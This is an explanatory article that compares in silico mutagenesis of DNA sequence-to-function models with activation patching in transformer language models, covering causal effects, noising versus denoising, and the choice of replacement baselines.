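# In silico mutagenesis in genomics compared with activation patching in language models

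## What are in silico mutagenesis and activation patching?

In silico mutagenesis (ISM) and activation patching are experimental methods for finding out what a trained neural network's output depends on. In ISM, which is used in genomics, a researcher changes the letters of a DNA sequence one at a time and records the effect on a model's prediction. In activation patching, which is used to study language models, a researcher replaces an activation, one of the internal values the model computes between its input and output, with its value from a run on a different prompt, and records the effect on the output. Neither method changes the weights the model learned in training.

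Experiments of this kind are unusually easy on a neural network. A doctor who gives a patient drug A cannot observe how that patient would have fared on drug B instead, a difficulty statisticians call the fundamental problem of causal inference. Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues (2020) point out in *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP* that language models avoid this problem, because one can run a model on the same sentence under any intervention. The same is true of DNA models, though a result from the model may not hold for real DNA.

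### Sequence-to-function models

DNA is a chain made from four bases, A, C, G and T. Some stretches encode proteins, but most do not. *Advancing regulatory variant effect prediction with AlphaGenome* (Avsec, Latysheva and colleagues, 2026) reports that more than 98% of observed human genetic variation lies outside the protein-coding regions. Part of this non-coding DNA regulates genes. Proteins called transcription factors recognise short patterns in it, called motifs, and bind to them, which raises or lowers the activity of genes. Changing one base can destroy a motif or create a new one. There are far too many possible changes to test them all in a laboratory, which is a large part of why researchers build models.

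A sequence-to-function model is a neural network that predicts a measured activity from DNA sequence. Activities commonly predicted include the binding of a particular protein, the amount of RNA a cell makes from a gene, and accessibility, meaning whether the DNA is packed loosely enough for proteins to reach it. In *Toward Interpretable and Generalizable AI in Regulatory Genomics*, Nagai, Murphy and colleagues (2026) restrict "function" to molecular activity that laboratory assays measure, which excludes what the DNA does for the cell or the organism.

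Networks compute with numbers, so the sequence goes in as a one-hot matrix. It has four rows, one per base, and one column per position. Each column holds a 1 in the row of the base that is present and a 0 in the other three. The sequence TGACTCA, one form of the motif that a family of transcription factors called AP-1 recognises, looks like this:

| | T | G | A | C | T | C | A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
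| **A** | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| **C** | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| **G** | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| **T** | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

To mutate a letter is to move a single 1 to another row of its column.

Kelley, Snoek and Rinn (2016) trained Basset, a network that takes in 600 such columns and returns, for each of 164 cell types, the probability that the DNA is accessible in that type of cell. AlphaGenome, which Avsec and colleagues at Google DeepMind published in January 2026, takes in about a million bases and predicts 5,930 human "tracks", each of which is a series of values along the sequence for one kind of measurement in one kind of cell or tissue.

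### In silico mutagenesis step by step

Take a sequence $x$ of $L$ bases and a model $f$ that returns a single number for it. First score the original sequence, which gives $f(x)$. Then change the first base to one of the three alternatives, leave everything else alone, and score the result. Do the same for the other two alternatives, restore the original base, and move on to the second position. The effect of putting base $b$ at position $i$ is the difference

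$$\Delta(i,b) = f(x_{i\to b}) - f(x),$$

where $x_{i\to b}$ is the original sequence with that one letter changed. A negative value means that the substitution lowers the predicted activity. With three substitutions at each position, a full scan takes $3L$ predictions on top of the first, the cost that *Improving deep models of protein-coding potential with a Fourier-transform architecture* also gives. That is 21 for TGACTCA and 1,800 for a Basset input.

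The differences fill a grid of the same shape as the one-hot matrix, which researchers usually draw as a heat map. Kelley and colleagues also reduce each column to a loss score, which is the largest drop that any substitution at that position causes, and a gain score, which is the largest rise. They print the sequence with each letter's height proportional to its loss score, so the letters on which the prediction depends most are the tallest. In their example, a 200-base region on chromosome 9 in embryonic stem cells, the tall letters match the AP-1 motif, and laboratory measurements confirm that AP-1 proteins bind there. A high loss score marks a working motif that a mutation can damage, while a high gain score can mark a stretch that is one letter short of a motif.

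The function $f$ must return a single number. For Basset, a natural choice is the probability for one cell type. A model that predicts a profile of values along the sequence has no such obvious choice, and Nagai and colleagues warn that how the profile is reduced to one number can strongly affect the resulting map. When Avsec and colleagues scanned an exon (a segment that cells keep in the finished RNA) of the gene *U2SURP*, for instance, they used AlphaGenome's splice junction score averaged over tissues.

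In silico mutagenesis takes its name from a laboratory technique, saturation mutagenesis, in which biologists synthesise huge pools of DNA fragments to make every possible mutation of a sequence, then measure the activity of each mutated version. "In silico" means that a trained model predicts the activity instead.

Two models from 2015 brought the idea into deep learning for genomics. DeepBind, a family of networks that predict which sequences a given protein binds, was presented with "mutation maps", which combined a heat map of every possible point mutation with letters sized by importance. DeepSEA, which predicts accessibility, protein binding and chemical marks on the proteins that package DNA, used a scan of 3,000 substitutions over a 1,000-base input. Each effect was measured as the change in log odds rather than the difference in probability. Basset followed in 2016 with the loss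 and gain scores.

Researchers now use ISM mostly to explain predictions that a model has already made. For example, some patients with T-cell leukaemia carry a small insertion several thousand bases away from *TAL1*, a gene that promotes cancer when it is too active. AlphaGenome correctly predicts that the insertion raises *TAL1* activity. To find out why, Avsec and colleagues ran ISM on both the normal sequence and the patients' sequence. In the normal sequence, no mutation within 40 bases of the site had any predicted effect on the gene. In the patients' sequence, the ISM map showed a motif for the transcription factor MYB at the insertion, which agrees with laboratory findings from 2014. It also showed a nearby motif, of a type that ETS transcription factors bind, that affected the prediction only in the patients' sequence. Nobody yet knows what this second motif does. These results also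 show that an ISM map is specific to one sequence, and that changing a few letters of the sequence can change the map.

Engineers also use in silico mutagenesis. *Sequence–activity mapping and model-guided engineering of the phenol-responsive DmpR–Po σ54 promoter* describes a scan of 1,000 versions of a bacterial promoter, the stretch of DNA where the reading of a gene starts. Testing three substitutions at each of 156 positions in every version required 468,000 predictions. Computing time still limits what people scan. A complete map of a million-base AlphaGenome input would need about three million predictions, which could take up to five weeks on one graphics processor at just under a second per variant. Published maps therefore tend to cover short windows, such as one of 20 bases in the AlphaGenome paper.

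### The parts of a transformer

Activation patching makes its edit inside the model, so it needs a little more background. Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer splits its prompt into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and predicts the next token. It turns each token into an embedding, a list of several hundred or several thousand numbers, which then passes through a stack of layers. Each layer computes something from the list and adds the result back to it. The running list at each position is called the residual stream.

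Attention heads and MLP (multilayer perceptron) layers do the adding. An attention head moves information between positions. At each token, it assigns weights to that token and the ones before it, then adds in a weighted mixture of information from them. An MLP layer works on each position separately, passing the list through a bank of simple units called neurons. GPT-2 small, which OpenAI released in 2019 and which is often used for this sort of work, has 12 layers, each with 12 attention heads and one MLP. Since every head and every MLP makes its own addition to the stream, a researcher can swap one addition and leave the others in place. A "component" is any part that a researcher can patch in this way, including a single neuron or a direction in the space of activations.

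After the last layer, the model converts the residual stream at the final position into one number for every token in its vocabulary. These numbers are logits. A standard function, the softmax, turns them into probabilities that sum to one. Patching experiments often compare just two candidate answers, a right one $r$ and a wrong one $r'$, through the logit difference:

$$\mathrm{LD}(r,r') = \mathrm{logit}(r) - \mathrm{logit}(r') = \log\frac{p(r)}{p(r')}.$$

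The second equality follows from the definition of the softmax. A logit difference of zero means that the model gives both answers the same probability, and each additional unit multiplies the ratio of their probabilities by about 2.7. This scale is much the same as the log odds that DeepSEA's developers chose.

### Activation patching step by step

A capable language model completes the prompt "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome". *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) uses this example to show how one might find the model components that handle the landmark. The procedure needs a second prompt that changes the landmark and as little else as possible, such as "The Louvre is in".

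1. Run the model on the Louvre prompt and cache (that is, save) its activations.
2. Run it on the Colosseum prompt and note the logits for "Rome" and "Paris".
3. Run the Colosseum prompt again. When the computation reaches the chosen component, say the MLP in layer 5, overwrite its output with the one cached from the Louvre run. Let the later layers compute as usual from the altered value.
4. Read the logit difference between "Rome" and "Paris" and compare it with the unpatched run.
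5. Repeat for every other component of interest.

If the patch in step 3 pushes the answer from "Rome" towards "Paris", that component carried information about which landmark the prompt names. If the answer doesn't change, either the component carried no such information or the rest of the model did not depend on it. The two prompts should have the same number of tokens, so that each position in one has a counterpart in the other.

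Heimersheim and Nanda argue for patching a component rather than switching it off because the activations on this prompt hold many facts at once: that the sentence is in English, that it concerns a location, and that the landmark is the Colosseum. Setting an activation to zero disturbs all of them, while patching changes only what differs between the two prompts. The choice of the second prompt therefore determines what the experiment can find. Patching in activations from "Il Colosseo è dentro" would point to the components that track the language of the prompt. Using a pair of prompts ending in "is in the city of" and "is in the country of" would point to the components that select which attribute of the Colosseum to recall.

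By convention the prompt that produces the behaviour under study is the clean input and its altered partner is the corrupted input. The walkthrough above copies corrupted activations into a clean run, which is noising. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, describe the reverse procedure, denoising, in which clean activations go into a corrupted run and the question is whether they bring the right answer back. They rescale the result so that it is comparable between prompts:

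$$\frac{\mathrm{LD}_{\text{patched}} - \mathrm{LD}_{\text{corrupted}}}{\mathrm{LD}_{\text{clean}} - \mathrm{LD}_{\text{corrupted}}}.$$

A value of 0 means the patch had no effect, and 1 means it fully restored the clean behaviour. For example, suppose the logit difference between "Rome" and "Paris" is 4 on the Colosseum prompt and −4 on the Louvre prompt. If patching one layer's output from the Colosseum run into the Louvre run raises the difference to 1, the normalised effect is (1 + 4) / (4 + 4), or about 0.63.

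### Where patching came from

Before activation patching, researchers usually studied a language model's internals by training a probe, a small separate model that predicts some property from the activations. A successful probe shows that the activations contain the information, but not that the model uses it. Around 2020, several groups turned to interventions to test whether the model uses it, and they took different approaches.

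Vig and colleagues studied gender bias in GPT-2 using mediation analysis, a method borrowed from medical statistics, where it separates a drug's direct effect on a patient from the effects that pass through some intermediate step. After "The nurse said that", GPT-2 gave "he" about 0.14 times the probability of "she". With "man" in place of "nurse", the ratio rose to about 13.1. To measure how much of this change passed through a given neuron, they kept "nurse" in the prompt and set that neuron to the value it took in the "man" run. This is activation patching, though they didn't use that name. They found much of the effect in relatively few components.

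In *Neural Natural Language Inference Models Partially Embed Theories of Lexical Entailment*, Geiger, Richardson and Potts (2020) tested whether a network had learned a particular algorithm. They trained the language model BERT to judge whether one sentence follows from another when negation is involved. ("Dance" entails "move", but "not move" entails "not dance".) A simple algorithm solves this task by working out the relation between the two words, then reversing it if the sentence contains "not". When they intervened on BERT's internal states, they found evidence that the model follows the same causal pattern, at least on large subsets of the examples.

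A year later Geiger, Lu and colleagues (2021), in *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks*, set out the general method with a toy example. A network adds three numbers, and the hypothesis is that it first computes the sum of the first two at some internal location. The experimenter runs the network on (4, 5, 6), saves the activation at that location, and pastes it into a run on (1, 2, 3). If the hypothesis is right, the output should change from 6 to 4 + 5 + 3 = 12. Any other answer counts against it. The patch tests a precise prediction about what the activation contains, which is more demanding than checking whether the output changes at all. They called the operation an "interchange intervention", and *Causal Abstraction* (2023), a later work on the theory, credits it to Geiger's papers of 2020 and 2021.

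Two papers from 2022 made the technique popular for large generative models. Kevin Meng and colleagues used a version called causal tracing to find where GPT-2 XL, a larger version of GPT-2 small, recalls facts such as the location of the Eiffel Tower. They corrupted the prompt by adding random noise to the embeddings of the subject, restored activations from the clean run, and located the recall in the middle MLP layers at the subject's last token. Kevin Wang and colleagues studied a grammatical task in GPT-2 small and tried to explain all of the model's behaviour on it. Heimersheim and Nanda list interchange intervention, causal tracing, resample ablation and causal mediation analysis as other names for activation patching, though some writers use some of these names for particular variants.

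### The indirect object identification task

The task that Wang and colleagues chose, indirect object identification (IOI), has become a standard test case for patching. A typical prompt is "When John and Mary went to the office, John gave a book to", and the right continuation is "Mary", the indirect object. John, the subject, appears twice, so the model has to predict the name that appears only once. GPT-2 small does this well.

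IOI suits patching because corrupted inputs are easy to make. Zhang and Nanda replace the second "John" with "Mary", which gives "When John and Mary went to the office, Mary gave a book to". This is an ordinary sentence of the same length with the opposite answer. The logit difference between "Mary" and "John" should be positive on the clean prompt and negative on the corrupted one. Patching each attention head in turn takes 144 patched runs for each pair of prompts, which is few compared with the $3L$ predictions of ISM.

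Wang and colleagues found a circuit (a set of components that together carry out one behaviour) made up of attention heads. In outline, duplicate token heads are active at the second "John", attend to the first one, and signal that the name has occurred before. Induction heads supply a similar signal by another route. S-inhibition heads, where S stands for subject, pass this information to the end of the prompt and steer later heads away from the repeated name. Name mover heads, active at the last token, then copy the name they attend to into the output. Zhang and Nanda measured the name movers over 500 clean prompts and found that they place on average 0.58 of their attention on the indirect object. The circuit also has negative name movers, which make the right answer less likely, and backup heads, which take over when a name mover fails.

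The table compares the two procedures. Both measure how a model's output changes after one edit. The last row gives the conclusion people usually draw from each procedure, which in both cases goes beyond that measurement.

| | In silico mutagenesis | Activation patching |
|---|---|---|
| **Target of the edit** | One base of the DNA input | One internal activation, such as the output of an attention head |
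| **Replacement** | Each of the three other bases in turn | The same component's activation from a run on another prompt |
| **Readout** | Change in the predicted activity | Change in the output, often the logit difference between two answers |
| **Usual conclusion** | These bases, and the motifs they form, drive the activity | These components carry out the behaviour |

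## What causal effect does each method measure?

In silico mutagenesis and activation patching both run the same network twice and subtract one output from the other. In silico mutagenesis changes the input, and the effect can reach the output by every route through the network. Activation patching changes the value of one component, which can affect only the parts downstream of it. The rest of the network still processes the original input.

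### Total, direct and indirect effects

The notation that Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues use in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (2026) fits both experiments. Let $x$ be the original input, $x'$ the altered one, and $M$ a component, which takes the value $M(x)$ when the network runs on $x$. Write $Y(x, M(x'))$ for the output when the network runs on $x$ but the experimenter has set $M$ to the value it takes on $x'$. An ordinary run, with nothing overwritten, is $Y(x)$. Three differences matter:

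$$\begin{aligned}
\text{total effect} &= Y(x') - Y(x)\\
\text{indirect effect through } M &= Y(x, M(x')) - Y(x)\\
\text{direct effect} &= Y(x', M(x)) - Y(x)
\end{aligned}$$

ISM measures the total effect. If $x'$ is the sequence with base $b$ at position $i$, the first line is the $\Delta(i,b)$ of the heat map. No component appears in that line, so a total effect does not implicate any particular part of the model, as Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues (2024) note in *The Quest for the Right Mediator*. Activation patching measures the indirect effect. The direct effect is the change that bypasses $M$, which the experimenter measures by altering the input while holding $M$ at its old value.

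Judea Pearl, a theorist of causal inference, illustrated the distinction between direct and indirect effects with a drug that gives patients headaches. The patients take aspirin for the headaches, and the aspirin also acts on the disease. The drug's indirect effect passes through the aspirin. Its direct effect is what would remain if every patient took only as much aspirin as they would have taken without the drug.

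A network small enough to work by hand has one input $x$, one component $h = 3x$, and the output $y = h + 2x$. The input reaches the output through $h$ and also by a route around it. Change $x$ from 1 to 0:

| Run | $x$ | $h$ | $y$ | Change in $y$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original input | 1 | 3 | 5 | |
| Edit the input | 0 | 0 | 0 | −5 |
| Patch $h$ alone | 1 | 0 | 2 | −3 |
| Edit the input, pin $h$ | 0 | 3 | 3 | −2 |

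The input edit lowers $y$ by 5 and the patch lowers it by 3. Both numbers are correct, but they measure different effects. The remaining 2 comes through the path that the patch did not change. Here the direct and indirect effects add up to the total because $y$ is a sum. If the network multiplied the two contributions instead, there would be a remainder, called an interaction effect.

Editing a model's input and intervening on its activations support different conclusions. When Vig and colleagues replaced "nurse" with "man", the ratio of "he" to "she" rose from 0.14 to 13.1, a total effect of 13.1/0.14 − 1, or about 92.6. Averaged over nearly 3,000 prompts about professions, the total effect was about 112 in GPT-2 small and 0.12 in a copy of the network with random weights. These input edits are enough to establish that training produced the sensitivity to gender, but they can't show where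 in the model the effect arises. To find out, Vig and colleagues intervened on attention heads, using a different set of sentences, and found that intervening on 10 heads together matched the effect of intervening on all 144.

### Where the two experiments coincide

An input edit is a patch made at the earliest possible point in the model. Overwriting the embedding of "Colosseum" with that of "Louvre" has exactly the same result as typing the prompt with "Louvre" instead. In a DNA model, the equivalent is overwriting columns of the one-hot matrix.

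The methods also measure the same effect at the other extreme, when a researcher overwrites the entire residual stream after some layer, at every position, with its values from $x'$. The later layers have no other source of information about the prompt, so they compute what they would have computed on $x'$, and the output is $Y(x')$. The indirect effect therefore equals the total effect. Because this is true whichever layer the researcher picks, the result does not help locate where in the model the effect arises.

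Patching becomes informative when it replaces fewer activations. *Look Before You Leap* (2023) describes an experiment on Pythia-2.8b, an open language model, using pairs of prompts that each contain a context and a request for something in it. The experimenters copied the residual stream at the last token from the first prompt's run into the second's. When they patched before layer 13, the model answered the second prompt as usual. When they patched after layer 27, it gave the first prompt's answer. Somewhere in between, it answered the first prompt's request using the second prompt's context. This is good evidence that at those layers the last position already holds the request but not yet the answer. Editing the text could not have shown at which layers this happens.

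*Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) uses prompts built from movie reviews to compare how far a patch at one place moves the log odds of "terrible" over "great" with how far switching the whole input moves them (the total effect). The total effect helps show how large a patch's effect is, since a shift of one logit is half of a two-logit total effect but only a tenth of a ten-logit one.

### What the edited part means

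In silico mutagenesis changes DNA bases, whose chemical identity is known before any experiment. An A at position 70 is adenine in every DNA model, and a laboratory can synthesise the mutated sequence and test it. Activation patching changes the activations of components such as the ninth head in the ninth layer of GPT-2 small, which exists only in that network and whose function researchers have to discover.

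Patching can show that a component matters, but determining what the component does is hard and requires more evidence. Mueller and colleagues report that attention heads almost always have several unrelated functions, so a head's activations typically aren't enough to tell what it does. Single neurons often have several functions too, and whole layers are even harder to interpret because they carry many features at once. *Copying Before Suppression* (2026) distinguishes what two interventions show about how models handle repeated names. Replacing the second occurrence of a name with a third name tests whether the model is sensitive to the repetition, but not where or how the model uses it. Researchers can locate the information by replacing the residual stream at one position, though this doesn't identify which feature of it matters.

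ISM's advantage here is smaller than it looks, because a letter's identity is known in advance but its role in gene regulation is not. Koo, Majdandzic and colleagues (2021) point out in *Global importance analysis* that ISM scores the importance of each single-letter change separately and does not measure the effect size of a whole motif. Reading a row of tall letters as "an AP-1 site" is an interpretation. Biologists can check it against catalogues of known motifs, but nobody has a comparable catalogue for attention heads.

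### Necessity and sufficiency

The philosopher David Lewis proposed in 1973 that an event E depends causally on an event C if E would have occurred had C occurred, and would not have occurred had C not occurred. The first condition is close to what researchers in both fields call sufficiency and the second to what they call necessity, and each field has an experiment to test each condition.

In genomics, as Nagai and colleagues summarise the practice, removing a feature from a sequence tests necessity and inserting it into randomised sequences tests sufficiency. ISM belongs with the removals when it breaks a motif that is already there. For insertions, Koo and colleagues generate random sequences $x_1, \dots, x_N$, embed a pattern $\phi$ in each, and average the change in the prediction:

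$$\hat{I}(\phi) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\left[f(x_n^{\phi}) - f(x_n)\right].$$

Each term in the sum is a total effect on one sequence. Averaging 1,000 of them, as they did for a model of how proteins bind RNA, washes out whatever else happens to be in any one background. (How to generate the backgrounds is a choice of baseline, and it can change the answer.)

Tests of necessity and sufficiency can disagree. Toneyan and Koo (2023), in *Interpreting Cis-Regulatory Interactions from Large-Scale Deep Neural Networks for Genomics*, ran both on Enformer, a model that predicts gene expression from long stretches of DNA. They divided the sequence around each gene into tiles of 5,000 bases. To test necessity, they shuffled one tile and recorded the change in predicted activity at the site where transcription starts. To test sufficiency, they kept that tile and the one containing the start site,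 and shuffled everything else. Tiles that mattered in the intact sequence often had little effect when the rest was shuffled, which suggests that most of these genes need several regulatory elements at once. Some other tiles had a larger effect when the rest was shuffled, perhaps because neighbouring elements had been competing with them.

Laboratory biologists also choose between testing necessity and testing sufficiency. According to *Multiplex, single-cell CRISPRa screening for cell type specific regulatory elements*, the vast majority of screens have switched candidate elements off, which tests necessity. Switching elements on can reveal those that are sufficient to drive a gene even when none is individually necessary.

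For language models the corresponding pair is noising and denoising. They use the same formula with the two inputs exchanged:

$$\begin{aligned}
\text{noising} &= Y(x_{\text{clean}}, M(x_{\text{corrupted}})) - Y(x_{\text{clean}})\\
\text{denoising} &= Y(x_{\text{corrupted}}, M(x_{\text{clean}})) - Y(x_{\text{corrupted}})
\end{aligned}$$

In the additive example, with $x = 1$ as the clean input, noising $h$ lowers $y$ from 5 to 2 and denoising it raises $y$ from 0 to 3. The two changes are the same size because the network only adds. In a real transformer, the sizes can differ. The term "natural indirect effect" is also ambiguous. Vaidyanathan and colleagues warn that Pearl and Tyler VanderWeele, another theorist of causal inference, define it with the rest of the system in opposite states.

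Heimersheim and Nanda interpret noising as testing whether a component is necessary to maintain the behaviour, and denoising as testing whether it is sufficient to restore it. Neither result implies the other, which they illustrate with an invented circuit that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An attention head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron in the next layer responds to the two words together by raising the logit of "Prize". The corrupted prompts are random words. Noising the head, the neuron or either word's embedding breaks the completion, so noising finds the whole circuit. Denoising finds only the neuron, because restoring the head brings back "Nobel" but the neuron still receives a random word in place of "Peace".

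The neuron's restored value comes from the clean run, where the neuron had already received everything the earlier parts of the model supplied, so we can't conclude that it produces the answer alone. A component that passes the denoising test is sufficient only in the sense that the information needed for the answer goes through it.

The result reverses when two heads are redundant, meaning that either can do the job alone. Noising one head changes nothing because the other still works, while denoising either one restores the answer. A researcher who ran only noising would see that neither head is necessary on its own but miss that the model needs at least one of them.

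The terms "necessity" and "sufficiency" can also refer to different experiments. *Punctuation and Predicates in Language Models* (2025) uses "necessity" for setting one token's activation to zero and "sufficiency" for setting all the others to zero. This sufficiency test is harsher than denoising, which leaves the rest of the network with activations from a real, though corrupted, prompt.

Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, argue that patching can show only sufficiency, not necessity. In their view, necessity is a claim about what would have happened on a specific input, and it requires a model that specifies what stays fixed. They disagree with Heimersheim and Nanda partly because the two groups define "sufficient" differently. Joshi and colleagues mean enough to shift the output, while Heimersheim and Nanda mean enough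 to restore the right answer. The objection seems too strong for a single prompt, because the network itself specifies what stays fixed, and one can rerun the same prompt with the component changed. It does hold against the wider claim that the model has no other way to produce the behaviour. As a practical step, Joshi and colleagues recommend running both noising and denoising.

### Three claims that are easy to confuse

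Recall the scan of a region on chromosome 9 with Basset, where the tall letters matched the AP-1 motif. Three statements about it sound alike:

1. Changing this letter lowered Basset's prediction for this sequence.
2. Basset generally uses AP-1 motifs to predict accessibility.
3. AP-1 proteins help to open the DNA in living cells.

ISM shows how changing a base in the input sequence changes the model's prediction. Activation patching shows how changing an internal activation changes the model's output. For example, copying one MLP output from a run on the Louvre prompt into a run on the Colosseum prompt moved the answer towards "Paris". Both findings are unusually secure for empirical claims, because the experimenter sets the edited value exactly, holds the weights and the rest of the input fixed, and can repeat the run at will. *Quantifying the role of neurons for behavior is a mediation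 question* (2019) explains that neuroscientists, by contrast, typically record only a tiny share of a brain's neurons. An unrecorded neuron may drive both the recorded one and the behaviour, and this confounding makes it impossible to work out how much of an effect passes through the recorded neuron. Artificial networks avoid this problem because every neuron can be recorded.

This kind of control does not support the second claim, which is about sequences or prompts that nobody ran. Heimersheim and Nanda state that a patching result holds only for the distribution of prompts used to produce it. Joshi and colleagues give the example of a model that refuses harmful requests. If changing an activation changes how often the model refuses, the experimenter can say that intervening there changes refusal under the tested conditions, but not that this is *the* refusal mechanism or that it will hold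 up against new attempts to trick the model. Using more inputs helps, and so does averaging over backgrounds, as Koo and colleagues do, but an average still depends on which inputs went into it.

Researchers often write as if they had established the second claim when they have only established the first. Joshi and colleagues annotated 186 claims from 50 interpretability papers and judged that about half could be read as stronger than the evidence supports. They assigned verbs such as "encodes" to levels of causal strength, so the figure measures loose wording at least as much as wrong conclusions. Lin and Liu (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims*, list what a circuit claim based on patching assumes: that the chosen components cover all the causal routes, that the patch doesn't activate normally dormant circuits, and that the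 metric captures the behaviour of interest. In an audit of 10 papers, they found none with a section stating such assumptions. A larger audit of 30 papers found the same, but this is weak support because the coders worked from titles and abstracts, which would rarely mention such a section.

The third claim matters far more in genomics because people run ISM largely to learn about cells, whereas they don't patch a language model to learn facts about the world, such as where the Colosseum is. When Vig and colleagues wanted to connect their model to society, they needed data from outside the model. They compared total effects with people's ratings of how strongly each profession is associated with men or women, and found moderate correlations of 0.35 to 0.45.

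Koo and colleagues describe their own measure as a causal effect "through the lens of the DNN" (deep neural network), limited by how well the network has learned the relationship between sequence and function. Toneyan and Koo likewise treat such findings as hypotheses to test in the laboratory. Even a model that had learned its training data perfectly could miss part of an effect, because the "total" effect includes only the routes that exist inside the network. For example, *Corgi*, the model in *Context-aware sequence-to-function model of human gene regulation*, takes in DNA and the activity levels of genes that regulate other genes, so its developers could simulate switching off one regulator by changing one number. The predictions barely changed. One explanation they offer is that losing one regulator in a cell alters others, which alter others in turn, while the simulation keeps the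 rest fixed. They compare the result to measuring a cell moments after the change, before it has settled into a new state.

A surprising ISM map can therefore mean that the biology is surprising or that the model is wrong. Nagai and colleagues note that an interpretation may be misleading because the model generalises poorly, even if the interpretation method is sound. Repeating the scan won't distinguish between these possibilities, because it returns the same map each time.

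## How much depends on the replacement value?

The size of an effect in ISM or activation patching depends on both the original value and its replacement. Changing an A to a G can have a different effect from changing it to a T. Similarly, setting an attention head's output to zero can have a different effect from replacing it with the head's output on another prompt.

### Three other bases, one score

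The standard ISM scan tries all three alternatives at each position, which avoids the choice for as long as the researcher keeps all three numbers. The choice returns when the researcher boils them down to one score per position, for example to set the height of a letter. Here are two invented positions and four ways to summarise them:

| | Position 1 | Position 2 |
|---|---|---|
| **Effects of the three substitutions** | −0.6, −0.1, +0.1 | −0.2, −0.2, −0.2 |
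| **Average change** | −0.2 | −0.2 |
| **Largest drop** | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| **L2 norm** | 0.62 | 0.35 |
| **Centred score of the original base** | +0.15 | +0.15 |

The two positions are equally important when scored by the average effect. Position 1 is three times as important when scored by the largest drop, which is Basset's loss score, because one base causes a large drop there. Koo and colleagues use the L2 norm, the square root of the sum of the squared effects, so a rise counts the same as a drop. Centring subtracts the average effect over all four bases, including the zero for the original, so it compares the original base with a typical base at that position. Centring is a simple case of what Nagai and colleagues call gauge-fixing, which changes the scores but not the function the model computes.

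All of these summaries are valid. The largest drop is useful for finding dangerous mutations, and the centred score for estimating how much the existing letter contributes.

### Blanks, random bases and shuffles

A single substitution can leave most of a motif intact. To remove a whole motif or a longer element, researchers replace every letter in it, so they have to choose a replacement sequence.

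One option is to replace bases with N, the symbol for an unknown base, which is usually a column of zeros in a one-hot matrix. This is meant to show what the model predicts without knowing those bases. But the zeros themselves also affect the prediction, and they may be outside the training distribution.

Filling the gap with random bases tests what the model would predict with unrelated DNA there, but it can also change the sequence's GC content, the share of its letters that are G or C. If a stretch has 70% GC content, drawing the four bases with equal probability lowers that to about 50%. A fall in the prediction could then come from losing a motif or from losing GC content. Models respond to GC content. Koo and colleagues trained networks on 244 laboratory experiments that measured how strongly proteins bind short RNAs. Placing GCGCGC near one end of a sequence that already held the protein's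 preferred motif affected the predicted binding in nearly all the experiments. They don't know why, but suspect a step in the laboratory protocol.

Shuffling the original letters keeps the GC content fixed and tests whether their order matters. An ordinary shuffle still changes how often particular letters are neighbours, which matters in human DNA because the pair CG is rare overall but common near the start of many genes. A dinucleotide shuffle avoids this problem by preserving the count of every neighbouring pair. However, a shuffle cannot reveal the effect of anything it preserves. If a model bases its prediction entirely on the number of CG pairs, a dinucleotide shuffle will leave the prediction unchanged, and a researcher could wrongly conclude that the stretch doesn't matter.

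### How far the methods agree

Baranwal, Baranwal and Tandon (2026), in *The Dark Regulome*, compared three of these replacements. They scored 30,448 elements around 92 genes to find non-coding DNA that might influence genes involved in brain tumours. Their main model, Caduceus-Ph, is a language model trained to fill in hidden DNA letters, so it outputs letter probabilities instead of a measured activity. An element's score is the change in the average log-probability of the letters within 10,000 bases of the gene's start when N replaces every letter in the element.

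For 9,512 elements around 32 of the genes, they repeated the scan with shuffled letters and with random bases:

| Methods compared | Rank correlation | Shared among the top 100 |
|---|---|---|
| **N and shuffling** | 0.745 | 32 |
| **N and random bases** | 0.750 | 30 |
| **Shuffling and random bases** | 0.889 | not reported |
| **All three** | | 28 |

Baranwal and colleagues read this as agreement, since chance alone would put about one element in both top-100 lists. The lists do agree on the broad pattern, but if a laboratory tested the top 100 candidates, about 70 of the 100 elements would be different if it had used shuffling instead of N.

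The correlation can be high even when the top-100 lists differ, because the two measures depend on different elements. Elements more than 10,000 bases from the gene's start score almost zero, so any method that separates nearby elements from distant ones will get much of the ranking right. The top 100 are about 1% of the elements, and their order depends on differences between large scores.

N is probably the unusual replacement. Shuffling and random bases give nearly proportional scores, with a Pearson correlation of 0.985. The definition of the score also suggests that N is the outlier, because the score includes the replaced letters themselves whenever they lie within the 10,000-base window. In that window, every class of element scores between 0.94 and 0.96 per 1,000 bases replaced with N. Since the score averages over about 20,000 positions, this is roughly 19 units of log-probability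 per N, compared with only 1.4 per letter for guessing evenly among the four bases. Most likely, the score mostly reflects the low probability the model assigns to N, and hence the length of the element. A sequence-to-function model, which predicts activity, would not have this particular problem, so the low overlap may not carry over to such models.

### Averaging over many backgrounds

Any single random or shuffled sequence may contain a motif by chance. Koo and colleagues' global importance analysis averages a pattern's effect over many background sequences. This removes the effects of chance motifs, but not of anything the backgrounds have in common.

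Koo and colleagues therefore tried seven sets of 1,000 backgrounds. One set came from a profile model, which draws each letter independently using the base frequencies at that position, so the sequences keep position-dependent biases but lose motifs. Two sets came from shuffling real sequences, one with an ordinary shuffle and one with a dinucleotide shuffle. The other four were real sequences, grouped by how strongly the protein bound them in the experiment. Real sequences keep all the natural structure, but they may share patterns that the researcher hasn't noticed.

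The results held across all seven. For the protein RBFOX1, for example, each extra copy of the motif UGCAUG added about the same amount to the network's predicted binding. Koo and colleagues warn against expecting this robustness elsewhere, because the experiment's RNA sequences were designed to be diverse. For models of protein binding in real genomes, they suggest using sequences that the protein does not bind as backgrounds. *TSPTFBS 2.0*, a set of models for plant transcription factors, follows this approach. Its developers inserted each motif at five positions in 1,000 unbound sequences and averaged the results.

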